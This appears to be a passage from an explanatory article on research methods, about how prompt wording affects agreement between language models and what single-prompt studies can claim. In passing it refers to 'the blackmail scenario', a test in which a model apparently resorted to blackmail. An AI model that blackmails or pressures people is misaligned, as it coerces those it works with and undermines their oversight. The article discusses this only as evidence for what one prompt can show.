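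| It survives both and exceeds agreement among people | The models share a tendency, probably from training | The prompts may still have something in common, or the human group may be unusually varied |

In Berg and colleagues' study, six of the seven models almost never reported subjective experience without the self-referential prompt, so their reports fit the first row. Occupations in the one-word census come close to the third row, since 33 percent of people and 32 percent of models said "doctor". Oak comes close to the fourth, since it dominated the models' answers with and without the one-word instruction and was much less common among students, but every version of the prompt still asked the models to name a tree.

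Real results are seldom this clear, because agreement usually shrinks without disappearing. If the correlation between models is 0.7 on the same prompt and 0.3 on different prompts, the first and second rows each describe part of the agreement, so reporting both correlations is more informative than choosing one row.

### Whether a reworded prompt asks the same question

A new prompt may measure a different trait, so low agreement across prompts does not necessarily mean that the original result was an artifact. For example, some people use "precious stone" only for diamonds, rubies, sapphires and emeralds, but would call an amethyst a gemstone. This difference in meaning may partly explain why diamond's share was much larger when the prompt said "precious stone" instead of "gemstone".

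The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify a general conclusion based on one prompt. If two wordings that seem interchangeable measure different traits, a study that used only one wording measured only one of the traits, and the researchers have to name that trait in their conclusion. If they state the result as though the wording didn't matter, they can't then dismiss a failed replication because it used another prompt.

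Researchers can make the case that a reworded prompt means the same as the original before they see any answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities, did this well. A language model rewrote each of 285 prompts, and the researchers dropped any rewrite that either of two judges rejected. They kept 262, read 50 of them and found no changes in meaning. They selected rewrites without using the tested models' answers; discarding rewrites that changed the answers would have made the results look stable whatever the models did. Across four models, the rewrites produced no statistically reliable shift in the behavior under study.

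*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried to measure how equivalent its prompts were. People rated whether pairs of prompts required the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100, and three language models gave average similarity scores of 79 to 84 percent. The prompts' embeddings had an average similarity of 0.93, although the prompts shared relatively few words. The judges' verdicts still varied considerably between versions of the prompt. The human ratings are the most relevant measure, but an average of 76 leaves some room for differences in meaning. The embedding score adds less, because much of it may reflect the shared topic.

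Even careful rewording can change the answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several versions of an instruction for labeling business data. Replacing words with synonyms changed the result by 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance, but turning verbs into nouns changed it by 16.5 points. The version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8.4 to 28.1 points. The paper compares this with survey research, where people can also answer equivalent questions differently.

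A further test is to give both wordings to people. If people's answers shift in the same way as the models', the rewording probably changed the question's meaning. If only the models' answers shift, a method effect is more likely. An outside measure for each wording would also help, because if the two prompts measure two traits, each should predict something different about how models behave elsewhere.

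Two prompts can be equivalent for one claim and not for another. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe life on other planets, using six wordings of the request, and scored how novel the descriptions were. It separately measured whether the models ranked in the same order under each wording and how far their scores moved. On average, a model's score moved by 0.49 to 2.38 points, depending on which two wordings were compared, and Mistral Large 4's average ranged from 5.16 to 7.97. A new wording that raises every score by two points changes how inventive the models appear, but not which one appears most inventive.

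### No list of prompts to sample from

Pollsters can draw names at random from a list of voters, but researchers have no list of all the ways to ask a model about libraries, and no agreed way to decide how often each should appear in a sample. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* makes this point about the description "a prompt that announces an evaluation", which fits a huge number of prompts and gives no rule for choosing among them.

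In its statistical analysis, *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats its three prompting strategies (a basic prompt, step-by-step reasoning and a version that imitates looking up documents) as a sample from a broader universe of common strategies. That is a reasonable universe, but the researchers chose the strategies themselves, so the calculation can't show whether those three are typical. The study will underestimate the prompt's effect if the chosen prompts are more alike than the rest, and may overestimate it if the researchers looked for extremes.

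A partial solution is to state which prompts the claim covers and then draw from that group as openly as possible. Researchers could sample requests from records of real conversations for a claim about ordinary users, or collect prompts from earlier papers for a claim about published research. Schwager and colleagues used five versions of each part of a prompt, which combine into hundreds of prompts. This is a more limited alternative because the researchers had already chosen all the wordings. In each case, reporting the result for every prompt lets readers see whether a few unusual ones determine the average.

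### What a study with one prompt can claim

A study with one prompt can report how its models answered that prompt under a particular scoring method. It can't attribute agreement between them to the models' values, preferences or abilities in general, and adding more models doesn't change this. Its error bars also apply only to that prompt, so the paper should state this limit and print the prompt in full.

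A single prompt can show that a behavior is possible, as the blackmail scenario did. It can also support comparisons between models, between training stages, or between models and people, as long as the conclusion is about their responses to that prompt.

Studying a single prompt is sometimes enough. Suppose several employers use different models to screen job applicants, but all with the same prompt from one software supplier. An applicant whom one model wrongly rejects may then be rejected by the others too. A study of that exact prompt can measure how often this happens, and the count should include agreement caused by the wording.
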